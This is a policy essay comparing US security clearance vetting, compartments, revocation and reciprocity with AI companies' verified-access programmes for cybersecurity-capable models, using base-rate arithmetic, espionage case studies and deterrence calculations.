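A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the method, considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. The table shows the results at two settings of the same test, with the last row calculated using the formula.

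| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare innocent people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The more lenient setting classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify about 99.9% correctly.

The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if examiners tested one random spy and one random innocent employee, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten. The National Research Council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate. It drew its accuracy estimates from 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, and an honest employee may not be sure of the true answer when asked about ever having revealed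 secrets to an unauthorised person. Spies may also learn to control their responses. The council also plotted 52 sets of laboratory results against curves with indexes of 0.81 and 0.91. At 0.81, catching 8 of the 10 spies would mean flagging roughly 3,400 innocent people, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves.

The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It said that if agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors also screen for some rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive, and no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph.

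### Aldrich Ames

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985 and passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the CIA lost virtually all its Soviet agents because officials failed to stop him.

Ames showed signs of deception on polygraph tests in both 1986 and 1991. In 1986 he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, and the examiner accepted his explanation that his work made him worry about such approaches. In 1991 he reacted to a question about concealed contacts with foreigners, but a different examiner repeated the test four days later and passed him. Neither of the 1991 examiners had the results of a new background investigation, in which colleagues described Ames living well beyond his salary,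 but the first still wrote that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

The 1991 result made investigators less suspicious and was one of their reasons for pausing the inquiry that autumn. They had also lost time on a false positive. One of Ames's colleagues had been spending far more than a CIA salary, and the only investigator on the case took a year to establish that the money came from a spouse's inheritance.

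Investigators made more progress when they started from the damage. They listed 198 employees who had known about the lost agents and chose 29 for priority attention. One of them was a spy, so the base rate was 1 in 198 on the full list and 1 in 29 in the priority group, far higher than in the CIA as a whole. The investigators identified Ames by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. An AI provider that searches its records after an attack also benefits from a higher base rate.

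### Fifty thousand applicants

Suppose 50,000 people apply for trusted access to a hacking model, and 0.1% of them, or 50, are malicious. The company's checks flag 70% of malicious applicants and 2% of honest ones, and it refuses everyone they flag. These numbers are illustrative. The company would refuse 35 malicious applicants and admit 15. It would also refuse 999 honest people, so only 3.4% of its refusals would be correct.

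The table changes the base rate and leaves the quality of the checks alone.

| Malicious share of applicants | Malicious, refused | Malicious, admitted | Honest, refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 15 | 999 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 350 | 150 | 990 | 26% |
| 5% | 1,750 | 750 | 950 | 65% |

Most refusals are correct once about 2.8% of applicants are malicious. As that share rises, more attackers also get in. At 5%, the company can defend its refusals much more easily, but it has admitted 750 people who intend harm.

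At 0.1%, the company refuses about 29 honest people for every malicious one it stops. This is worthwhile if admitting an attacker does more than 29 times as much harm as turning away a defender. A ransomware attack on a hospital would probably do that much harm. But some of the 35 malicious people stopped would have achieved little with the model, and others will find a different one, while some of the 999 honest people refused would have found and fixed serious flaws.

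Interviewing flagged applicants before refusing them would spare most of the honest ones and let few of the attackers through. If reviewers interviewed all 1,034, and the interviews cleared 90% of the honest people and 10% of the malicious ones, the company would refuse about 100 honest applicants and still stop 31 or 32 attackers. At half an hour each, the interviews would take about 517 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work to approve some 900 more honest users. The gain would be smaller if both checks had the same weakness, such as reliance on documents that an attacker could forge. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods in this way, but it found no serious studies of how well they worked together.

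### How rare spies are

The best public data on American spies come from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 people who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) raises the count to 209 and includes related offences such as leaks and illegal exports of military technology.

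The number of known spies active in a single year peaked at 35 in 1985, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. That is about one spy for every 120,000 clearance holders. The ratio is crude because some of the 35 worked for other agencies or had no clearance, and many more spies may have gone undetected. Even if there were ten undetected spies for every known one, the rate would be about 1 in 11,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 in the council's example. If examiners had tested all 4.3 million people at the stricter of the council's two settings, they would have caught 28 of the 35 spies and flagged about 688,000 innocent people.

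Adjudicators can't solve this problem by looking for typical spies. About 80% of the 150 showed at least one concern covered by the adjudicative guidelines, such as debt, heavy drinking or ties abroad. That figure is the guidelines' sensitivity, measured with hindsight. Herbig and Wiskoff could not calculate the false positive rate, because they did not know how many loyal clearance holders had similar problems. They concluded that such problems could not by themselves predict espionage.

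Motives have also changed. According to Herbig, money was a motive for 45% of spies who began in the 1980s but only 28% of those who began from 1990 onwards. Divided loyalties came second in the later group, at 22%. A credit check would be unlikely to catch someone who spies out of sympathy for another country and takes no payment.

Screening is even harder because most people who spy don't intend to when they apply for a clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff found that, with a few exceptions, spies decided later, when they had the opportunity and their circumstances had changed. The study gives no exact count but recommends shifting resources from initial vetting to checks on people who already hold clearances.

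The exceptions were serious. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets, and he then spied from inside the State Department. Ana Montes travelled to Cuba in 1985 for training that included practice polygraphs, and later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. At least six of the 150 spies gained or kept clearances while already spying. One of them, James Clark, had been in a spy ring for ten years when he received a Secret clearance in 1986.

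The success rate in the AI example would also fall if some attackers decided to do harm only after they were screened. Suppose only 25 of the 50 eventual attackers mean harm when they apply. A screen with a nominal sensitivity of 70% would then stop about 18 of the 50, little more than a third, and admit the other 32.

Some spies never face vetting. Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 43% had no clearance at the time. Across the whole study, the most common method for people without clearances was to work with an accomplice who had access. An attacker could similarly ask a friend who is approved to use an AI model to run a request.

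### Why AI applicants may be worse, and easier to catch

Malicious people are probably more common among applicants for AI access than among applicants for clearances. Employers and sponsoring agencies turn away many unsuitable people before they can apply for a clearance, and the rest know that investigators will check their police records. Anyone can apply for OpenAI's and Anthropic's individual tiers from home and at little cost. A criminal approved to use a hacking model can also put it to use that day, while a new clearance holder may wait years for access to anything worth selling.

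A higher base rate of bad actors among applicants for AI access means more attackers get in, but it should also make entry checks more productive than they are for governments. Flagged applicants are more likely to be bad actors, and more of the bad actors will already intend harm when they apply. The base rate is probably lower for tiers restricted to organisations with a record of security work, because applicants need an employer to get access, as they do for a clearance.

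An AI company could estimate its own base rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of applicants, including people it would normally approve. It would need a large sample. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain one malicious applicant on average. If investigators found none in that sample, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3%.

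### What nobody can count

Governments can't easily tell how well their screening works. When an agency rejects someone who would have become a spy, no espionage follows, and the person's file looks the same as the file of a rejected applicant who would have been loyal. Agencies also have no files on people who decided not to apply.

The record of spies who got through is incomplete too. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that some cases remain classified, that the government has identified some spies without prosecuting them, and that others have never come to light. The number of publicly known cases tripled in the 1980s partly because the government had become more willing to prosecute spies openly, so the increase doesn't by itself show that vetting got worse.

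An AI company could measure part of its screening performance directly by hiring testers to apply with forged documents, invented employers or borrowed identities, without telling the reviewers. If 30 of 100 such applications succeeded, the checks would have a sensitivity of about 70% against those methods. The test would not measure how often the checks catch attackers who use their real names and have clean records.

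### The case for screening anyway

Screening can be worthwhile even if it catches few people, because it increases the effort and money an attack requires. In the AI example, a malicious applicant has a 30% chance of approval. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting in within three attempts is 66%. The checks will barely slow down an attacker who needs only a new email address for each attempt, but many criminals will give up or look for an easier tool if each attempt requires a convincing false identity and a registered business.

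Identity checks also link what users do to their names, which could help police find someone who applied honestly but turned to crime a year later.

Some people will not apply if they expect a check. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some people who were security risks from applying and some employees from breaking the rules. It also thought screening led more people to admit violations, which may help explain why polygraphs revealed so much in the 1996 study of background investigations. These benefits depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does.

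The Ames case is some evidence that polygraphs can deter spying. Ames later claimed he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. A convicted spy's account of what he might have done is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because he recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he learned of the test, though passing it gave him confidence.

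The council warned that too much faith in screening could lead agencies to relax other security measures. An AI company would make the same mistake if it monitored users less closely because they had passed its checks. The 15 attackers it admitted in the example would then have a more capable model and less supervision than an ordinary customer.

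## Need-to-know and compartments

Any screening will pass some people who mean harm or come to mean it later, so the clearance system also limits what each cleared person can reach. Under the need-to-know rule, people get a piece of classified information only if their assigned work requires it, and the person who holds the information has to check that it does. An engineer who asks a colleague for a file on another project should expect questions about identity, clearance and the reason for asking.

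The colleague can often judge whether someone needs access, because they know the work. But people also like to be helpful, as Snowden's coworkers were when they gave him their logins.

### Getting into a compartment

The government keeps a list of who may see its most sensitive material. The Pentagon runs special access programmes, and the intelligence agencies have similar controlled access programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*. FAS, a research group that follows government secrecy, reports that the Pentagon's programmes can contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects. The existence of some programmes is secret.

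Suppose a secret radar programme needs an engineer. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), someone already in the programme must nominate the engineer, who can't apply directly, and explain in writing why the work requires access. The engineer must have a final clearance, be enrolled in continuous vetting and have filled in an extra questionnaire within the past year. Security officers review the package without repeating the background investigation, and a designated official decides whether to grant access.

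The engineer signs an agreement and then receives a briefing on what the programme must protect and how. Officials can also set a quota of places for each organisation and post. A military reservist who also works for a contractor on the same programme takes up two places, so officials can end one kind of access without affecting the other.

When the engineer's work no longer requires access, a security officer debriefs them and records the exit. The same normally happens to anyone posted elsewhere for more than 180 days. The engineer can remain cleared for other work and is still bound to secrecy unless the government releases them in writing.

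### Looser after 2001, tighter after 2013

Strict need-to-know rules can keep information from people who could use it. Almost every assessment of the September 11 attacks concluded that intelligence and law enforcement agencies had failed to share information that might have given warning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* (2007). After the attacks, Congress removed legal barriers to sharing between these agencies.

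Wider sharing also exposed more material to leaks, as officials found when WikiLeaks published State Department cables. Markle's *The Sweet Spot* quotes a 2011 report to Congress on the dilemma that intelligence is valuable only if it reaches the people who need it, but the risk of compromise rises as more people see it.

After Snowden abused his access as a system administrator, the NSA planned 40 security measures. The DOD Office of Inspector General (2016) examined the seven that limited and monitored users with special privileges. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had at least partly carried out four of these. It had designed a new model for system administration, counted its administrators, introduced two-stage login checks for them, and required two people to be present for some kinds of access.

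According to SC Magazine, the NSA was also supposed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, reduce the number allowed to move data on removable media, and oversee what privileged users did. These three measures address Snowden's conduct more directly than most of the four the agency had started. The two-person rule, for example, covered data centres and machine rooms, but Snowden copied files over the network.

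Even the four measures had gaps. Government Executive (2017) reports that the NSA had not fully introduced the two-stage checks or consistently secured its server racks. FCW says the agency cut the number of system administrators, while Federal Times says it failed to reduce the number of privileged users. Both can be true because privileged users can include staff who are not system administrators.

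The NSA had three years and a very strong incentive to take access away from people, and it still struggled. An AI company can avoid much of this trouble by not granting access until someone needs it.

### Turning access on

OpenAI's Daybreak works this way. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that after OpenAI approves a bank, for example, nothing changes for the bank's staff until an owner of the bank's workspace, its shared account, enables Daybreak for particular users or groups. If the bank's own software calls the models directly, an owner must enable Daybreak separately for each project. The default project isn't eligible, so nobody gets looser safeguards just by working in it.

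Daybreak is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, even for enabled users. Unless they switch it on before making a request, the standard refusals apply. OpenAI advises customers to start with a narrow scope, such as one code repository, and to name in advance who will run the work and who will review it.

GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval, and by default software can call it only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who stole the bank's access key would also need a way to send requests from one of those addresses. The list doesn't restrict which systems the bank's staff can attack with the model's output.

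Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how Anthropic issues a grant to an organisation and an administrator assigns the grant to a workspace. On Enterprise plans, administrators assign it to a role instead. For the two higher tiers, administrators can add only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation using the Console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. Smaller customers on Team plans have less control, because Defense Access applies to every user on the account.

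The table compares these arrangements with a special access programme.

| | Special access programme | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asks | Someone already in the programme | The organisation or individual that wants access | The organisation or individual that wants access |
| Who chooses the users | A government official | The customer's workspace owner | The customer's administrator, on most business plans |
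| Limit on numbers | Quotas by organisation and post | None published | 75 for Red Team Access, 25 for Specialized Access |
| What access covers | A named programme or part of one | Enabled users or projects, and approved models | Assigned workspaces or roles, at one tier |
| When access ends | When the work ends, or usually after 180 days away | When the customer or OpenAI removes it | When the customer or Anthropic removes it |

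### Limits by target and subject

Both companies also restrict whose systems a user may work on. Anthropic's approval covers a customer's own systems and independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs Anthropic to approve each service separately, and in a managed service only the firm's staff may prompt the model. OpenAI has a separate scheme for security firms with clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says these firms agree on the boundaries of each job with the client, and that safeguards can include logging and human oversight. In both schemes, the people doing the work have a large say in its scope.

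Limits by subject are closer to compartments. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity tasks into four categories for the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, identifying flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, developing an exploit is high-risk dual use, and writing malware is prohibited. Whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation, and a holder of classified information has to ask much the same questions.

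### Matching credentials to answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more detailed system. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and choose a credential for each. As the model produced an answer, software would identify the answer's category and check whether the user had the required credential. If not, the system could refuse and tell the user what to provide. In doubtful cases, it could answer but keep fuller logs for review.

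In Wybitul's biology example, anyone could get basic knowledge, but protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR would require an identity check, which costs less than $2. Questions about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise would require a biosafety certificate. Attackers can split a dangerous question, such as how to help a virus evade the immune system, into smaller, harmless-sounding ones like these, but under Wybitul's scheme they would need a certificate for the smaller ones too.

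The case for the scheme is strongest for requests that models now refuse. If a provider offered verification only for those, honest users would have a way to get answers without losing any access they have now. Requiring verification for answers that are now freely available would inconvenience some people, though perhaps not many in biology. Wybitul estimates from the topics of a million conversations with Claude that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. The figure for cybersecurity would probably be much higher, because security questions are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

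The paper has several acknowledged gaps, despite its more confident title. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest users also need. Software will misclassify some answers. Some researchers live in countries that don't issue the right certificates. A record linking people's names to their questions could leak or be used for surveillance. Nobody had tested any of the proposed ways of sorting answers for this purpose.

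Another problem is that a certificate shows someone's qualifications, which may have little to do with the task at hand. Peter Williams could presumably have met any professional standard for handling exploits while selling them to a Russian broker. The scheme would work better if users also had to link their access to a current project.

### Two weeks at a hospital

Suppose ransomware hits a hospital, and a member of its security staff has two weeks to find out how the malware works and whether any of it remains. She needs help with malware analysis but has no reason to write exploits.

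The hospital could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, both of which cover this kind of work. It should apply before an attack, since even Anthropic's two-day target is a long wait when the wards' computers are down. Once the hospital has approval, an administrator can create a Claude workspace containing only the responder and the required administrators, or an OpenAI role for her alone. The rest of the staff remain under the ordinary safeguards.

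These settings give access to the right person but don't closely match her task. Defense Access also covers checking whether flaws are real, and Blue covers reviewing code. Blue may also allow some exploit writing. OpenAI's setup guide suggests that customers test new access by requesting a working exploit for the React flaw, and it doesn't limit this test to Red. The guide warns that the model may refuse, but the hospital still can't assume that the lower tier rules out exploits.

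The hospital also has to enforce the two-week limit itself, because neither company's setup instructions include an expiry date for a user's access. Anthropic requires customers to replace access keys at least every seven days, but a new key restores the same access. If the administrator forgets to remove the responder, she could still have access a year later. An automatic end date would be simple to add, and the companies should probably require one for short jobs.

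She might also find that she needs more access. If the ransomware spread through a flaw that has no patch, she may want to attack a copy of another server to see whether it is vulnerable. A decision on Red Team Access could take longer than her assignment. The hospital could hire a testing firm already approved for client work, if one is available.

When there is an imminent threat to life, the head of a government agency can authorise the release of classified information to people who are not eligible for it. Officials must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and promptly report what they shared. An AI company could likewise give an approved hospital 48 hours of wider access, limited to one user and one copied server, and review the logs afterwards.

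### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials can put the radar programme's files in a compartment before anyone asks for them, but a model's abilities are harder to separate. Explaining how ransomware spreads requires knowledge of the attack it uses, and a user who understands the explanation is partway to building a copy. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 analysis by the AI security company Irregular, gives a simpler example. A port scanner, which looks for ways into a network, is little more than a script that makes a list and code that connects to each item on it, and each part looks harmless on its own.

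Separate models would allow firmer boundaries, and OpenAI's Cyber models are a step in that direction. But a provider would need a different model for every combination of skills, and Wybitul considers dozens of versions impractical.

AI users also largely declare their own needs. An individual applicant describes the work, and nobody inside the programme has to vouch for it. A company's administrator can block an employee who has no reason to use the tools, but that doesn't help if the whole company is dishonest. As Irregular notes, anyone can add a line claiming to own the system under test, and the provider often can't check.

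Even so, limits that depend on the customer's word can reduce the damage from one bad account. If the hospital gave one person access for two weeks instead of giving 20 people access for a year, the time in which someone could misuse or lose control of an account would fall from 7,300 account-days to 14. The risk wouldn't fall by as much, because a thief could target the responder and a single afternoon may be enough to produce an exploit. But a forgotten account would no longer work months later, and a key stolen from another project wouldn't unlock the special access.

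A stated purpose also makes the logs more useful. A request for an exploit is routine from a penetration tester, but it stands out in a workspace that the hospital set up for malware analysis. Irregular suggests granting provisional access and reviewing how people use it. Reviewers would have fewer ambiguous cases if they could compare that use with a specific task. A criminal could still lie about the task, but would then have to keep every request consistent with the lie or risk losing the account.

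## Losing a clearance and losing AI access

The threat of losing an account deters people only if the account is worth a lot to them. Losing a clearance can end a career, and someone who leaked secrets may also go to prison. A user who loses access to a hacking model, by contrast, can often find a substitute the same day. The clearance system also lets people who may be innocent reply, ask for a hearing and appeal, whereas in August 2026 OpenAI allowed no appeal against a failed verification.

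### How the government revokes a clearance

If an agency learns that a contractor's engineer has hidden an arrest for fraud, it can suspend the engineer's access immediately while it investigates. Revoking the clearance requires a longer procedure, which GAO described in a 2014 review. The Defense Department has since ordered reforms to its appeals, so some of the deadlines may have changed.

The engineer receives a statement of reasons, which explains the case in as much detail as national security allows, and has 20 days to answer. The engineer can ask for the documents behind the case and bring a lawyer at their own expense. An administrative judge reviews the file and holds a hearing if the engineer wants one, where the engineer can usually cross-examine people who made damaging statements. If the judge rules against the engineer, the engineer has 15 days to appeal to a board, which makes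 the final decision.

Government employees have weaker rights than contractors' staff. When a Defense Department employee appeals in person, the judge can only recommend a decision to an appeals board. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) doesn't let its employees call or cross-examine witnesses, according to GAO.

DHS revoked 113 clearances in fiscal 2013, when about 125,000 of its employees were eligible for access. Twenty-four employees took their cases to the department's final appeals board that year, and one got the clearance back. The earlier decisions may have been sound, or the board may rarely overrule them. The count of revocations understates how many people lose clearances this way, because many employees resign before the final decision and DHS then drops the case. Neither department could tell GAO how many people had received a proposal to revoke.

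### What courts can review

Someone who loses the final appeal can't expect much help from the courts, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older gun convictions missing from his job application, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy had no other job to give him and dismissed him.

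Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could not decide whether the Navy had been right about the clearance. The board could check only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps.

The Court reasoned that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person might behave, perhaps under pressure. It thought such predictions required expertise in protecting secrets, and that an outside body could not determine what margin of error was acceptable. But it left Congress free to pass a law allowing more review.

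Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress intended in a statute, but officials cite it for broad and even unchecked presidential power over secrets. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes "recurring" confusion over whether courts can hear a claim that a clearance denial was unconstitutional, for example because the agency discriminated.

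### Political revocations

This uncertainty matters most when a president revokes clearances for reasons that look political. In 2018 President Trump announced that he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and outspoken critic. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was involved in the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he withdrew access from a group that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms.

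Zaid, a lawyer, sued after the government revoked his clearance, without which he could not properly represent people whose cases involved classified information. He argued that the government had punished him for his choice of clients and had never reviewed his individual case. The government argued that the Constitution gives the president control over secrets, and that under *Egan* judges can't second-guess a decision about whom to trust with them. In December 2025 a federal judge, Amir Ali, sided with Zaid in a preliminary ruling, but agencies could still revoke his clearance for other reasons through their normal process.

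Zaid has the better argument. Under *Egan*, courts must respect an expert prediction about a particular person, and no agency had made one about him. AI companies could face a milder version of the same problem, because a researcher who publishes embarrassing flaws in a company's models may depend on that company for access. Staff with no stake in the dispute should decide whether to remove that access.

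### Staff who kept their posts

A revocation also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In September 2026 DHS's inspector general reported on U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides immigration and asylum cases. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (2026), 14 USCIS employees still held national security posts in April 2025 after the government had denied or revoked their eligibility. Ten of them had stayed on for an average of about seven years. One asylum officer lost a final appeal in March 2025 but was still in the same job in June, even though security staff had told the officer's supervisor that removal from the post was mandatory.

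DHS officials called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had held these posts for years without appropriate vetting (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). USCIS said it had kept the 14 away from classified information and sensitive duties. It also said that it made eight of the decisions before the 2017 guidelines, when it had less power to remove people. The inspector general replied that USCIS had no records showing that the employees had done only non-sensitive work.

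The 14 were fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 15,700 USCIS staff in such posts. The agency's defence is plausible for the older cases, but it doesn't explain the asylum officer. DHS policy never made anyone responsible for moving an employee after a final decision, so the security office could send its memo and treat the case as closed.

GAO identified part of this problem in 2014, when it recommended that DHS clarify what its security and personnel offices should tell each other about revocations. DHS did so in a 2016 memo, and GAO closed the recommendation. The asylum officer's case suggests that someone also needed to be responsible for acting on the shared information.

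Four of GAO's 2014 recommendations were still open in August 2026. Two are for the Defense Department, which has decided against one of them, a merger of its appeals boards. In the other two, GAO asked ODNI to measure the quality of revocation decisions and to consider a single procedure for all agencies. ODNI agreed with both at the time, and they are now the oldest on its unclassified list, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026). ODNI has collected counts of revocations and appeals, but GAO wants targets that would show whether the process works well.

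An AI company can switch off a banned user's account in seconds, but it relies on customers to stop their banned employees from borrowing a colleague's login.

### How AI companies remove access

In August 2026, five security researchers outside the United States and Europe lost access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said on a help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It called this "our error" and apologised. Users who received an email about it could reapply under the current rules, but approval was not guaranteed.

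The explanation suggests that the process had approved people it should not have, although OpenAI didn't describe the fault. Five cases are too few to show whether location played a part. People who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they may have needed for a job in progress, and had to prove their eligibility again because of the company's mistake.

The same page said that users could not retry verification or appeal the result. Support staff could fix technical faults and look into defensive requests that the filters had wrongly blocked, but they could not overturn or explain a verification result. Anthropic lets users appeal an account suspension through a form on its website. It is unclear whether the form also covers removal from its Cyber Verification Program.

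OpenAI has good reason to suspend access before hearing from the user, since an attacker can do harm quickly, but it has less reason to refuse a review afterwards. It could tell the user which rule and which session caused the suspension, allow a week for a reply, and have a second reviewer decide. It could leave out details about its filters that attackers could use, as the government leaves classified details out of a statement of reasons.

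### What each person stands to lose

Egan's case shows that someone can lose a job over a clearance decision. An engineer who has spent a career on classified work may also have trouble finding another job that pays as well. Leakers can also go to prison under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years per count for disclosing defence secrets and can bring a life sentence for passing them to a foreign government.

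AI companies have much weaker penalties. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids users from sharing or selling their access, but the penalty the company can most directly impose is closing the account. Hacking a hospital is a crime with or without an AI model, so a user who does it already risks prison, and the ban adds only the loss of the tool.

The value of the tool depends on the tier. Judging by OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, a user who wants help with attacks would lose little if Blue access were revoked, but a lot if Red access were.

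### A deterrence calculation

A simple model of deterrence assumes that people break a rule when they gain more from it than they expect to lose:

expected loss = probability of detection × loss if detected

The table applies this to three people, with invented numbers. The engineer's loss includes future pay and years in prison, roughly converted to money. The consultant loses some clients and works more slowly without the model. The attacker loses a forged identity and has to buy another.

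| | Cleared engineer selling secrets | Verified consultant selling an exploit | Attacker using a false identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Probability of detection | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss if detected | $3,000,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss | $900,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Detection rate needed to deter | Above 6.7% | Above 50% | No rate is enough |

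The government can deter the engineer even if it catches few leakers, because the engineer would lose so much. To deter the consultant, the AI company would have to catch more than half of such exploit sales, which is hard when the buyer uses the exploit elsewhere.

Even certain detection wouldn't deter the attacker if it came after the attack had paid off, so the company has to stop the account before then. If each attempt costs $2,000 and a successful one earns $50,000, attempts are profitable unless the company stops more than 96% of them in time. If stricter identity checks raised the cost of each attempt to $10,000, stopping just over 80% would be enough.

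Real people don't weigh gains and losses this neatly. Peter Williams sold the exploits even though his employer paid him more than the Russian broker did, presumably because he didn't expect to be caught. Prosecutors described no payment to Asif Rahman, so comparing financial gains and losses does little to explain why he leaked. A large penalty probably works best on people who, like the consultant, have a career to protect and time to think.

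### Finding another model

A banned user loses only what the model did better than the best available replacement. Someone banned by OpenAI can apply to Anthropic for access, or use an ordinary account elsewhere for the parts of the job that look harmless. They can also download an open-weight model, which its developer can't take back.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cybersecurity. On that estimate, a banned user could download a model that month about as good at hacking as the leading closed models had been in the spring. A ban would do little more than inconvenience an attacker who needed nothing better. They would need suitable hardware, but would also escape the provider's monitoring.

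A ban therefore hinders an attacker most when the task requires abilities that appeared in the past few months. That may still give defenders useful time to find and fix flaws with the newer model before attackers can exploit them with open-weight models. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders install the fixes.

### Raising the loss

AI companies could make a ban more serious by sharing it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers all refused the consultant, he or she would be left with an older or weaker model. Sharing would also spread mistaken bans, and it carries legal risks. It would do little to stop the attacker with a false identity unless providers could recognise the same person under a new name.

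Requiring a named person to sign a legal attestation would also give users more to lose from misuse. Suppose the head of a testing firm signs a statement that clients have authorised all its work. If the statement is false, the AI company may be able to sue, and prosecutors would have evidence that the firm knew it needed permission. The signatory would also have a personal reason to check what the staff are doing.

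If the AI company tells the consultant's employer about confirmed misuse, the consultant could lose their job, which probably matters more to them than losing the account. The company should review the evidence before it contacts the employer, because even a mistaken suspicion could get someone fired. As the Williams case showed, it should also report the misuse to someone at the employer who could not be involved in it.

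Referral to prosecutors is the strongest of these threats and the only one that can lead to prison. It requires evidence of a crime, so providers would need to keep usable logs. It also works poorly against attackers in countries that won't investigate or extradite them.

If these measures together raised the consultant's loss from $100,000 to $1 million, the expected loss at the same 20% detection rate would rise to $200,000, four times the gain from selling the exploit. A mistaken ban would also cost an honest consultant ten times as much. A company that can end someone's career should offer a procedure closer to the government's, with written reasons, access to the evidence and an appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision.

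## Reciprocity and credentials that work across AI providers

Under what officials call reciprocity, a cleared engineer who moves from one US agency to another is supposed to keep the clearance without a second investigation. A security tester whom OpenAI has approved normally has to start again with Anthropic. A credential that several AI companies accepted would spare honest users repeated vetting and could extend a ban at one provider to the others. But the government has required reciprocity for years and still struggles with it, mainly because its records are incomplete.

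### The five-day rule

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, set the reciprocity rule in *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), known as SEAD 7. An agency taking on a cleared person must search the government's clearance databases. If it finds a suitable investigation and a favourable decision at the same or a higher level, it must accept both. It may ask what has changed since the person's last questionnaire, but it can't demand a new one, order new checks or reconsider the old decision. It must finish within five business days after its security office receives the case.

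Reciprocity has seven exceptions. An agency need not accept a clearance if relevant new information has come up, if the last investigation is more than seven years old, or if the clearance is interim, limited or one-time. It can also decline a clearance that another agency granted with a formal exception, such as a condition. Clearances that an agency has denied, suspended or revoked don't transfer. A disqualification under the Bond Amendment blocks a move into compartments, special access programmes or nuclear secrets. The Director can approve extra requirements for an agency with unusual needs. The Director can also change the seven-year limit, which matters more now that continuous vetting has replaced reinvestigations.

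An agency could meet the five-day deadline in every case while its recruits waited for months, because several steps don't count towards it. If the engineer's new agency requires a polygraph that the old one did not, it must provisionally accept the old investigation, schedule the test and make a final decision afterwards, but neither the wait for the test nor the review of the results counts towards the five days. The time it takes to fetch an old file and the separate decision on whether the engineer is suitable for federal employment don't count either.

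### Why agencies repeat work

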